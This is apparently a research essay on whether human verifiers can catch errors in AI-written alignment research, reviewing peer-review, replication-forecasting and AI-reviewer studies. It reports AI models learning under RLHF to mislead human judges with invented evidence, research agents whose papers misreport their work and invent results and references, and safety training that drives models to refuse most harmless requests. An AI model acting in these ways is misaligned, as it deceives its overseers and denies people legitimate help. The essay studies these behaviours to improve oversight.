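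The researchers who carried out the ideas also made some changes. In six AI projects, they replaced an expensive human-rater study with an automatic evaluation, which reviewers then criticised. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions. The ideas came from a model that is now old, and all of them were about prompting, so the size of the gap may differ for current agents.

Wen and colleagues had their trained model predict whether the new method would beat the baseline in 33 comparisons from these unpublished projects. It was right 63.6% of the time. The model could not have seen the answers, because the projects were unpublished, but a simple rule such as "the new method wins" might have done as well.

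### Citations as a substitute for results

Experiments are expensive, so it is tempting to score judges by whether they can predict which papers will become influential. *TastyBench* tried this on AI models with 38 papers about improving reasoning through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. It fitted a line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

citations(t) = a + bt

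The criterion was the slope b, or "citation velocity". Models read summaries of two papers at a time and chose the more promising project, and an Elo system turned these choices into a ranking. None of the models ranked the papers well, even when told that only citations mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.525 even when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results.

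The paper concluded that the models didn't have superhuman taste, but not that they were worse than people, because no people had taken the test. It also gave reasons to doubt citations as a criterion. They may reflect an author's fame or access to computing more than the quality of the idea. The sample also contained only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it couldn't test whether a judge recognises ideas that fail.

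People might not have done any better. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from their 2014 NeurIPS experiment and found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers. A laboratory that selected verifiers by their ability to predict citations would probably get people who are good at predicting what will be popular. Popularity is an even worse criterion for alignment research, where a popular but unsound safety test could do harm.

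### Predicting which studies will replicate

Social scientists have much more experience forecasting research results. When a team repeats a published study with new participants, it often does not find the original result. Researchers have used surveys and prediction markets to ask experts which studies will replicate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as the forecast.

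Early tests of using prediction markets to forecast replications were encouraging. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that a market had correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of 41 psychology replications, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and market prices had a correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes.

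Later markets did less well. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that forecasts correlated with replication outcomes at 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, though the survey's correlation could easily be due to chance. Forecasters were also too optimistic. Those in the market expected 70% of the studies to replicate, but only 57% did.

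The largest test was SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that teams tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49%. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two ways of forecasting the outcomes. One used surveys and markets, and the other had small groups discuss each claim and combined their estimates. Of the 37 replications used to check the forecasts, the markets classified 73% correctly and the groups 68%.

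People predicting replications achieved an area under the curve of 0.76 with both methods, which is roughly comparable to picking the winner from a pair 76% of the time. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study picked the winner 49% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few replications and pairs, but the difference is probably real.

Expertise has made little difference. As part of SCORE, people with and without experience of assessing research judged claims from early papers about COVID-19, and teams then tested 29 of the claims. The experienced groups classified 61% correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference that chance could explain. Market prices and group averages combine many people's judgments, so they don't show which individuals a laboratory should hire.

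The SCORE programme's automated systems for predicting replication "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims", according to *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). Since then, the Center for Open Science has run three rounds of a public competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. In the first round, no team beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from predicting 50% for every claim. In the second, every team's best model beat it, and 78% of the claims that the models rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those they rated least likely.

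The third round shows that a forecaster can lose calibration while keeping most of their discrimination. Of the claims the models rated highest, 61% still replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The teams had seen that slightly more than half of claims replicated in earlier rounds, and they may have expected the same again. The new claims came from health research, and only 46% replicated. A verifier could make the same mistake by assuming that this year's agents write flawed papers as often as last year's did.

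### BrainBench

For a test called BrainBench, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues paired abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with versions that had the same background and methods but altered results. In 2024 they reported that 171 neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63% of the time, while language models averaged 81%. Expertise helped a little, as the fifth of participants who rated their knowledge of the topic highest were right 66% of the time.

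Wen and colleagues consider this an easy task, partly because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. An abstract contains clues about its own results, since authors choose which background to mention after they know what they found. An altered result may fit the rest of the text less well, so the neuroscientists' 63% may overstate how well they would predict the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

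### Why replication may be easier to predict

People predicting whether a study will replicate can use its original result. If the true effect is as large as the original study reported, a replication of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level when the original p-value was 0.05, and about a 94% chance when it was 0.0005. SCORE's replications were usually larger than the original studies, so the exact percentages differ, but a barely significant result from a small sample is still a warning sign. Wen and colleagues removed all results from their descriptions, so their researchers had no comparable evidence.

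Replication questions also cover a wider range of cases, from solid findings to flukes, whereas two methods from the same AI paper are often both reasonable and differ by a small margin. The winner may depend on details that a summary leaves out, such as how carefully the researchers tuned each method. Researchers also have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, so the published winner may not be the better idea.

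The forecasters in the replication studies also worked under better conditions. Market traders could earn money by being right, and members of the discussion groups could learn from each other. Wen and colleagues instead paid each researcher $50 for finishing a topic and simply counted their votes.

Another comparison suggests that evidence matters a great deal. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people read packets of relevant evidence and then answered yes-or-no questions about advances in AI. They got 73% right, while GPT-4o, an old model, got 52.5% right after reading the same packets. Some of the advances had already happened. Participants were supposed to skip any they recognised, but a few may have remembered the answer without realising it.

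If missing evidence is the main problem, experts' predictions should improve quickly when they see a small pilot experiment. A laboratory could have verifiers predict the result of a full experiment from the proposal alone, then again after seeing the pilot. The second prediction is closer to a verifier's actual job, because finished research always includes some results. The first is closer to choosing research directions before any results exist.

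## Finding the errors in finished research

Verifiers of finished research mainly check whether the results are real and support the conclusions. Rating a paper's overall quality is a different task, and fatal flaws explained few of the disagreements between the NeurIPS committees. A reviewer can also reject a flawed paper because it is dull, without noticing the flaw, and a laboratory that scored only verdicts would count this as a success. To measure how well people find errors, a laboratory has to know where the errors are, so researchers often use seeded flaws, which are errors they put into a paper on purpose.

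### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have run large experiments that test reviewers with deliberately flawed papers. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a made-up trial of a migraine treatment to every reviewer for an emergency-medicine journal. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ*, in which each reviewer received three flawed papers.

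| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt, 1998 | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major errors |
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter, 2008 | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.6 to 3.0 major errors (29–33%) |

*The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer in Godlee's experiment found more than five of the eight weaknesses.

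Schroter's reviewers found biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. In Baxt's experiment, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions. This is the most worrying figure for a laboratory, because judging what a result shows is half of a verifier's job.

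More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers had found the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them. Still, many reviewers rejected a paper without reporting this error, even though it was the most noticeable one.

The experiments may understate reviewers' ability to find errors, since a reviewer who has found one fatal error has little reason to list the other eight. The figures also leave out mistaken criticisms. This means that a reviewer who objected to everything would score highly, and that d′ can't be calculated, because it requires a false-alarm rate.

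The *BMJ* trial does offer some encouragement about selection. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of major errors found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had been equally likely to find each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4:

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) = 1.4

Luck therefore accounts for only about half of the variance. The other half reflects real differences between reviewers in skill, effort or subject knowledge. If those differences carry over from one paper to another, a test with four such papers would have a reliability of about 0.8.

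Several reviewers will also find more errors than one reviewer will. If each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working separately would find 66% of the errors and ten would find 97%. All ten could still miss subtle errors.

Reviewers also check papers less carefully when the results are positive. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* describes a 2010 trial in which reviewers received one of two versions of a made-up paper, with the same methods but different results. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors when the study showed no difference between treatments, and 0.41 when it had a positive result. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version. A verifier could likewise check an agent's work less carefully when the agent reports a success.

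### Training that rewards looking right

AI-written papers lack some of the clues that reviewers use to find errors in human-written ones. People who are careless with an experiment are often careless in describing it, but an agent can write fluently about an experiment that failed. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as citing papers that don't exist. And if Bowkis and colleagues are right, training on human approval leaves behind the errors that judges miss.

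Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test of this last idea. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers usually replace the people with an automatic score that imitates their ratings. The researchers trained small models this way to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

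| Task and source of the score | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Wrong judgments overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved of their work more often. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were still putting in as much effort. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models' training than before.

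The trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on writing and running tests. The programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests but failed others in the full set.

The result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

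The critique leaves little reason to trust the size of the increases in the table. But it is about the training, and people also accepted 30–47% of the wrong outputs from models before that training, so a few minutes of checking was not enough to reliably catch even ordinary errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made models use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) on a benchmark called Marketplace. After the training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating. This shows that approval and misleading language can rise together, but not how many errors a careful reader would miss.

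Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check in a limited time. When they rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller checker model also accepted, people could judge the solutions more easily, but the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. When they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the checker accepted, people also got worse at spotting the errors.

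How a laboratory trains its agents can therefore make its verifiers' work easier or harder. But the method needs problems with known answers, and much of alignment research has none.

### Reading the paper or inspecting the work

Journal reviewers usually see only the manuscript, but a laboratory can also give its verifiers the code, logs and raw results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this access changes the assessment of a paper. They had three AI agents each write 39 computer-science papers, from choosing the idea to running the experiments. An AI reviewer scored each manuscript out of 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to the files behind it, and the researchers inspected all 117 papers by hand.

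| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, they scored Claude Code's papers about as high as human submissions to the ICLR conference and half a point above Codex's. When they could also see the files, Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. Claude Code's papers were also six times as likely as Codex's to misreport the work, so a laboratory that chose between the two by their manuscripts would have favoured the one that misreported its work more often. Kimi Code's papers had the most equations and theorems and the fewest figures,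 and some of their experimental results were invented.

A paper could report its work honestly and still be weak. Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often ran only a small pilot study, which it correctly described as a pilot. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers deserved acceptance at a leading conference.

The two rounds used different AI reviewers with different instructions, so the fall in scores isn't purely an effect of seeing the code. The manuscript reviewer was also poor at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. On a set of 200 human-written ICLR papers, it scored the accepted papers an average of only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores. The researchers also didn't inspect the files behind any human papers, which have problems too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in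 which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

Luo and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). They used a balanced set of AI-produced research with and without hidden methodological errors, so guessing would be right about half the time. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, and audits that also used records of the agent's work were right 81.5% of the time. The manuscripts contained almost no usable evidence of the errors, so a more skilled reader of the manuscripts alone might have done little better.

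Code without records of the actual runs can still mislead a verifier. Some computer-science conferences award badges to papers whose code works, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that these badges only certify that the code can produce results. The numbers in the paper could come from a different run that happened to turn out better. A laboratory can address this more easily than a conference because it runs the agents on its own computers and can log every experiment, including those an agent doesn't report.

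Verifiers could also look at the evidence before they read the agent's account of it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes something similar for conferences, with an AI system that runs the submitted code and prepares a standard report for reviewers. The proposal has no results yet. A laboratory could test a simple version by giving half of its verifiers the files first and the other half the paper first.

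### When flaws are rare

Verifiers may miss more flaws as flaws become less common, as people do with targets in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 breast-cancer cases into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

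Wolfe's later experiments suggest that when targets are rare, people mostly change their threshold, becoming readier to decide that nothing is there, and not their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Several attempts to correct this with persuasion or rewards failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped.

It is uncertain how far this applies to reading research. People in these experiments see hundreds of pictures and spend seconds on each, while a verifier may spend hours on one paper. Nearly every paper also has some weakness, so verifiers regularly practice finding problems. But fatal flaws could still become rare enough that verifiers stop expecting them. The Alignment Project, a research fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, is concerned that people who audit AI systems will find it hard to keep paying attention because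 almost everything they see will be fine. It wants to fund research on remedies.

The rarity of flaws is probably not the main problem for now, since most of Kimi Code's papers and nearly a third of Claude Code's misreported the work behind them. It would matter more as agents improve. If half of the test papers contain a serious flaw but only one in a hundred does in daily work, verifiers' hit rate on the test may overstate the share of flaws they would catch in daily work. Mixing papers with planted flaws into the normal flow would give a better estimate and might also keep verifiers alert.

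### AI help for reviewers

OpenAI tested an early form of AI help in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. People working with it found about as many errors as the model alone, and reported fewer nonexistent errors than it did. Current models can review whole papers, and researchers have recently planted flaws to test what the models miss.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. GPT-5.5 found the most errors (71), and a commercial reviewing tool found the fewest (30). Together, the systems found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives similar figures for errors planted in astrophysics papers, where the best system found about 71% and the best single model about 62%.

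These rates are more than twice those of the medical reviewers, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak also made the errors harder to find after the models caught nearly all of the first set, so the score of 71 depends on the difficulty he chose.

Some AI reviewers are much worse. Two models adapted for reviewing machine-learning papers found fewer than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine-learning papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which scored the manuscripts in Zhang and colleagues' study, found 41% of the errors in the astrophysics papers but only 9% of the errors in citations. This may be one reason it scored papers with invented references generously.

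All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he deleted the statements that the study had been pre-registered and that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems flagged this. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Human verifiers might be most useful for noticing what a paper leaves out, though nobody tested whether people would do better on Litvak's papers.

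Finding more errors means checking more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about 7 of those 51 matched planted errors. All eleven systems together made 3,641 comments. Litvak did not measure how many of the unmatched comments were wrong. Some were probably right, because real papers contain errors of their own. An AI checker described in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper. So a laboratory can't dismiss every comment that doesn't match a planted error as a false alarm, and somebody has to check each one.

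In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct ones were important and well supported.

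The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the AI reviewers because they could make at most five criticisms of each paper and so could leave out their weaker ones, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents or exaggerating small problems. An expert in the subfield should be able to dismiss many of these.

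AI reviewers also repeat each other. In Kim and colleagues' study, criticisms overlapped 21% of the time between two AI reviewers and 3% of the time between two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, so the first AI reviewer added to a human panel contributes more new criticisms than the second. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges who made such similar errors that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

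This is consistent with Litvak's finding that pooling helps. A laboratory that collects every system's comments can find an error that only one system detects. In a majority vote, however, the systems that missed the error outvote the one that detected it.

Verifiers could also trust the AI too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading research is slower and leaves more time to reconsider, but a verifier who receives 50 plausible comments on a paper may also stop looking for problems that the comments don't mention.

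The Alignment Project treats it as an open question whether people tend to ignore AI help or follow it slavishly. Litvak and Kim and colleagues tested AI reviewers working alone, so their results don't answer the question. A laboratory could have verifiers record their own verdict before they see the AI's comments, then measure how often the comments lead them to correct a mistake and how often to make a new one.

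### A blinded test for alignment researchers

Evidence from medical reviewers, radiologists and psychology papers is only a rough guide to how well alignment researchers would catch errors in AI-written alignment research. In an appendix to a 2025 paper on AI governance, a researcher proposed testing this directly. AI safety researchers would receive faulty research, or work with a faulty model, in a blinded test of whether they caught the flaws.

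The governance paper calls the problem the "discernment gap", meaning the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-generated safety research. Its argument, like that of Bowkis and colleagues, doesn't depend on the AI trying to deceive anyone. The paper adds that early successes could make people complacent about checking.

The proposal's reasoning is that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to find complex ones, so a bad result would be informative. A good result would be less informative, because researchers who found every simple flaw might still be unable to tell whether a method would work on a far more capable system.

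The author has since written that the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Researchers who heard a short description of the idea tended to agree that the question was worth testing but were less sure that this design would test it. The author has largely stopped working on it.

The closest experiment so far is by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. As in the studies of AI-written papers, access to the underlying evidence made a large difference. But the teams knew the model was suspicious, which made their task easier than noticing a flaw in a paper that looks fine.

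A better test would include flawed papers by people as well as by agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors are harder to see in AI-generated research, and this comparison would show whether the same researchers miss more errors in the agents' papers. Some of the flaws should be natural ones confirmed by rerunning the code, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find. The test should also include sound papers, to measure false alarms.

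Such a test would take a lot of researchers' time but is feasible. Suppose researchers catch 70% of the flaws in human papers and 55% of those in AI-written ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experimenters would need about 160 verdicts on flawed human papers and 160 on flawed AI-written ones, and more if the same people judge many papers. At an hour per paper, that is 320 hours of reading, or 640 with an equal number of sound papers. For comparison, the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings.

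## Choosing research directions for AI workers

Verifiers judge research that agents have already done. Before that, somebody has to decide what the agents should work on. This direction-setting involves four kinds of choice:

- the problem, such as whether to work on deception or privacy
- the measure of success, such as which tests of deception a method has to pass
- the approach, such as whether to train a model on honest answers or edit its internal activity
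- the division of effort between lines of work, including when to give one up

A person can be good at choosing an approach and poor at choosing a measure or a problem, partly because feedback on these choices arrives at different speeds. An experiment often shows within hours whether an approach raises the score. A bad measure can go unnoticed for months because the scores still rise as hoped. People may never learn that they chose the wrong problem if nobody works on the one they passed over. Dividing effort among problems also takes some knowledge of several fields, while choosing an approach takes deep knowledge of one.

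### Starting agents from human ideas

Chen and colleagues tested human guidance on approach in August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in small models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safety rules). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score combined them:

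score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Here c is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on one benchmark. A method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero, and methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities did not count.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, at $150 an hour, and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully first, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

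A follow-up on jailbreaks compared teams of five agents that started with five different human ideas, one shared idea or none, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the difference was within the margin of error. Teams given five ideas tried more varied methods at first, but this difference disappeared after about 20 methods. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, agents with different assigned directions did better. The follow-up's newer model may need less help, or the jailbreak literature may be so large that agents find the good directions anyway.

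The agents often seem to have found the same directions as the researchers. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would have given without pressure.

The runs without a human idea still had a lot of human help. People had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The agents in both kinds of run read the same survey of earlier research, and their briefing included a one-line hint about how to improve on each benchmark. The researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, which is how people normally develop a method. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas.

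The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but the comparison favors the agents because their best was picked from about 150 scored methods, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and their scores followed a normal curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations, and some of that lead would come from luck in the scoring.

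Still, on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. These researchers knew the problems well enough to publish on them, but their first attempt was not always a good approach. Human guidance on approach added nothing in this experiment. The experiment did not test whether guidance on problems, measures or the division of effort would have helped, because people made those choices for both sets of runs.

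### How much the measure matters

The choice of measure made a large difference in the same study. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the team's best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method achieved 2% and −12% on two other benchmarks for the same failure.

They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. The agents' best methods typically achieved between 24% and 79% of the possible improvement on their own team's benchmark. On average, a team's winning method made almost no difference on the benchmarks that team had not seen.

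Two of the benchmarks also gave higher scores to models that refused more. On one of them, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals achieved 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for methods that passed. In the worst case, a trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without that check, a laboratory could have picked a nearly useless model as its safest.

These agents were good at finding approaches, but most of that skill was wasted because the measure was poor. This doesn't show that people choose measures better than AI would, because no agent had to choose one. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to methods that generalised, so they recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

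### Are problems and measures the scarce part?

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of work: carrying out a specified task, open-ended technical work within a field, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and judging what is worth pursuing. In March, Africa expected AI to carry out nearly all specified tasks within a year. He expected it to make people perhaps twice as good at forming precise questions, with no larger change within 18 months. He expected judging what is worth pursuing to be the last kind of work AI would take over.

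"Deceptive alignment" is one of his examples. Somebody has to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can offer 20 definitions, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the original worry.

Africa can cite benchmarks to show that well-specified tasks can be automated. He describes the quantitative evidence that precise questions are hard to form as "Thin!" and relies mostly on what researchers have told him. People working on three of the five research agendas he considers say they have not found the right precise questions. His evidence that strategic judgment is hard to automate is mostly that nobody claims to have done it, which is weak evidence because few people have tried to measure such judgment. Strategic judgment is also his own team's core function, which gives him an incentive to think it hard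 to replace. He does consider the opposite view, that taste is a shortcut for a search that a machine could carry out in full.

Africa also claims that choosing research directions well becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. This depends on whether people can tell if an attempt worked. If agents can test ten approaches overnight on a sound measure, it hardly matters which one a person would have picked first. The choice of problem and measure matters more when agents can finish ten projects but nobody can tell which succeeded, because easier execution then only produces more work of unknown value. The results of Chen and colleagues are therefore compatible with his argument.

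### What reviewers' scores predict

Research funders have been choosing directions for other people for decades, and some have recorded how they scored each proposal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score that ranks it against others. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis by economists of 130,000 NIH grants. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The pattern remained after the economists accounted for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers' scores reflected more than applicants' past success.

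Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, the only ones with much chance of funding today. Percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants at the second percentile or better stood out, but between 3 and 20 the score made little difference. The area under the curve was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% led to no citations.

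People have quoted the first analysis to defend peer review and the second to attack it, but they agree closely. The average grant in the first had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% fall is about 44 citations, which gives a rough correlation:

0.15 × 291 / 574 = 0.08

The correlation between grants' scores and their citations in the reanalysis was 0.09. Grants with better scores received more citations on average, but a score is nearly useless for predicting how a single grant will turn out. If a laboratory picked its agents' projects using scores with a 0.09 correlation to outcomes, it would get roughly 9% of the benefit of perfect foresight.

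### The projects nobody funded

These correlations are lower than they would be if the NIH had funded applications at random. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates this with a test for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores, who were too alike for the test to separate them.

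A standard formula gives the size of the effect, if the relationship is equally strong at all levels:

r(funded) = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and k is the standard deviation of scores among funded applicants divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If merit follows a normal curve and a funder takes the top fifth, k is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.50 among all applicants then shrinks to 0.26 among the funded ones. Working backwards, the 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would be about 0.19 among all applicants, which is still weak.

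Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH's own review centre, point to two further distortions. NIH staff funded about 15% of grants ahead of applications with better scores. They presumably saw strengths that the scores had missed, so the badly scored projects that got funded were unusually good. Staff also negotiated changes to many projects, especially those with worse scores, so reviewers had not always scored the research that was eventually done.

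Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones creates a different problem, because money helps people do research. In a review of 48 studies, 91% of those with an unfunded comparison group found some sign that review decisions predicted success, compared with 71% of those without one. The grants themselves probably caused part of this difference.

A laboratory deciding whether people should screen agents' proposals at all needs the correlation across all proposals, but one choosing among the last ten after rejecting the bad ideas needs the lower correlation among the proposals that remain. An American economic stimulus law once let an NIH institute fund 165 grants that had just missed the cut-off. They led to about as many citations per dollar as grants that had met it, though the 165 were smaller and shorter.

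Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. Few funders would spend public money on proposals their reviewers had rejected. A laboratory could run such a test much more easily, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour in model fees. It could have agents carry out a random sample of the proposals that people rejected, then check how often those people were wrong.

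### One enthusiast against the panel

Conferences offer a partial way around the problem, because researchers can follow rejected papers after they appear elsewhere. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of rescuing some of the 10,625 papers in its sample of ICLR rejections. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have produced papers 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than choosing by lottery. Reviewers' scores therefore contained some information about later citations even among rejected papers.

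Wang tested the case for "golden tickets", which some funders give to reviewers so that one person can approve a proposal the others would reject. The tickets are meant to save unusual work that only one reviewer appreciates and that averaging the scores would bury. When Wang ranked papers by how far one reviewer's score stood out above the rest, the top papers did no better than papers chosen by lottery. He also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer received almost the same number of citations as the papers without one.

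This is stronger evidence against treating a lone high score as a sign of hidden merit than against letting people use discretion. A reviewer with one golden ticket would save it for a special case and might know things that a score doesn't show. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers. Wang reports that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. Wang's own results come from finished papers, cover only the 70% of rejections whose citations he could trace, and concern average citations, whereas a golden ticket is meant to find rare breakthroughs.

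### Whose scores are worth having

Some reviewers could predict well even if the average correlation is near zero. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) looked for such reviewers using 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of medical research. They measured a reviewer's expertise on each proposal by how closely its text resembled the reviewer's publications. To correct for missing results from rejected proposals, they estimated each proposal's chance of being funded, then allowed for that chance when they related scores to later success.

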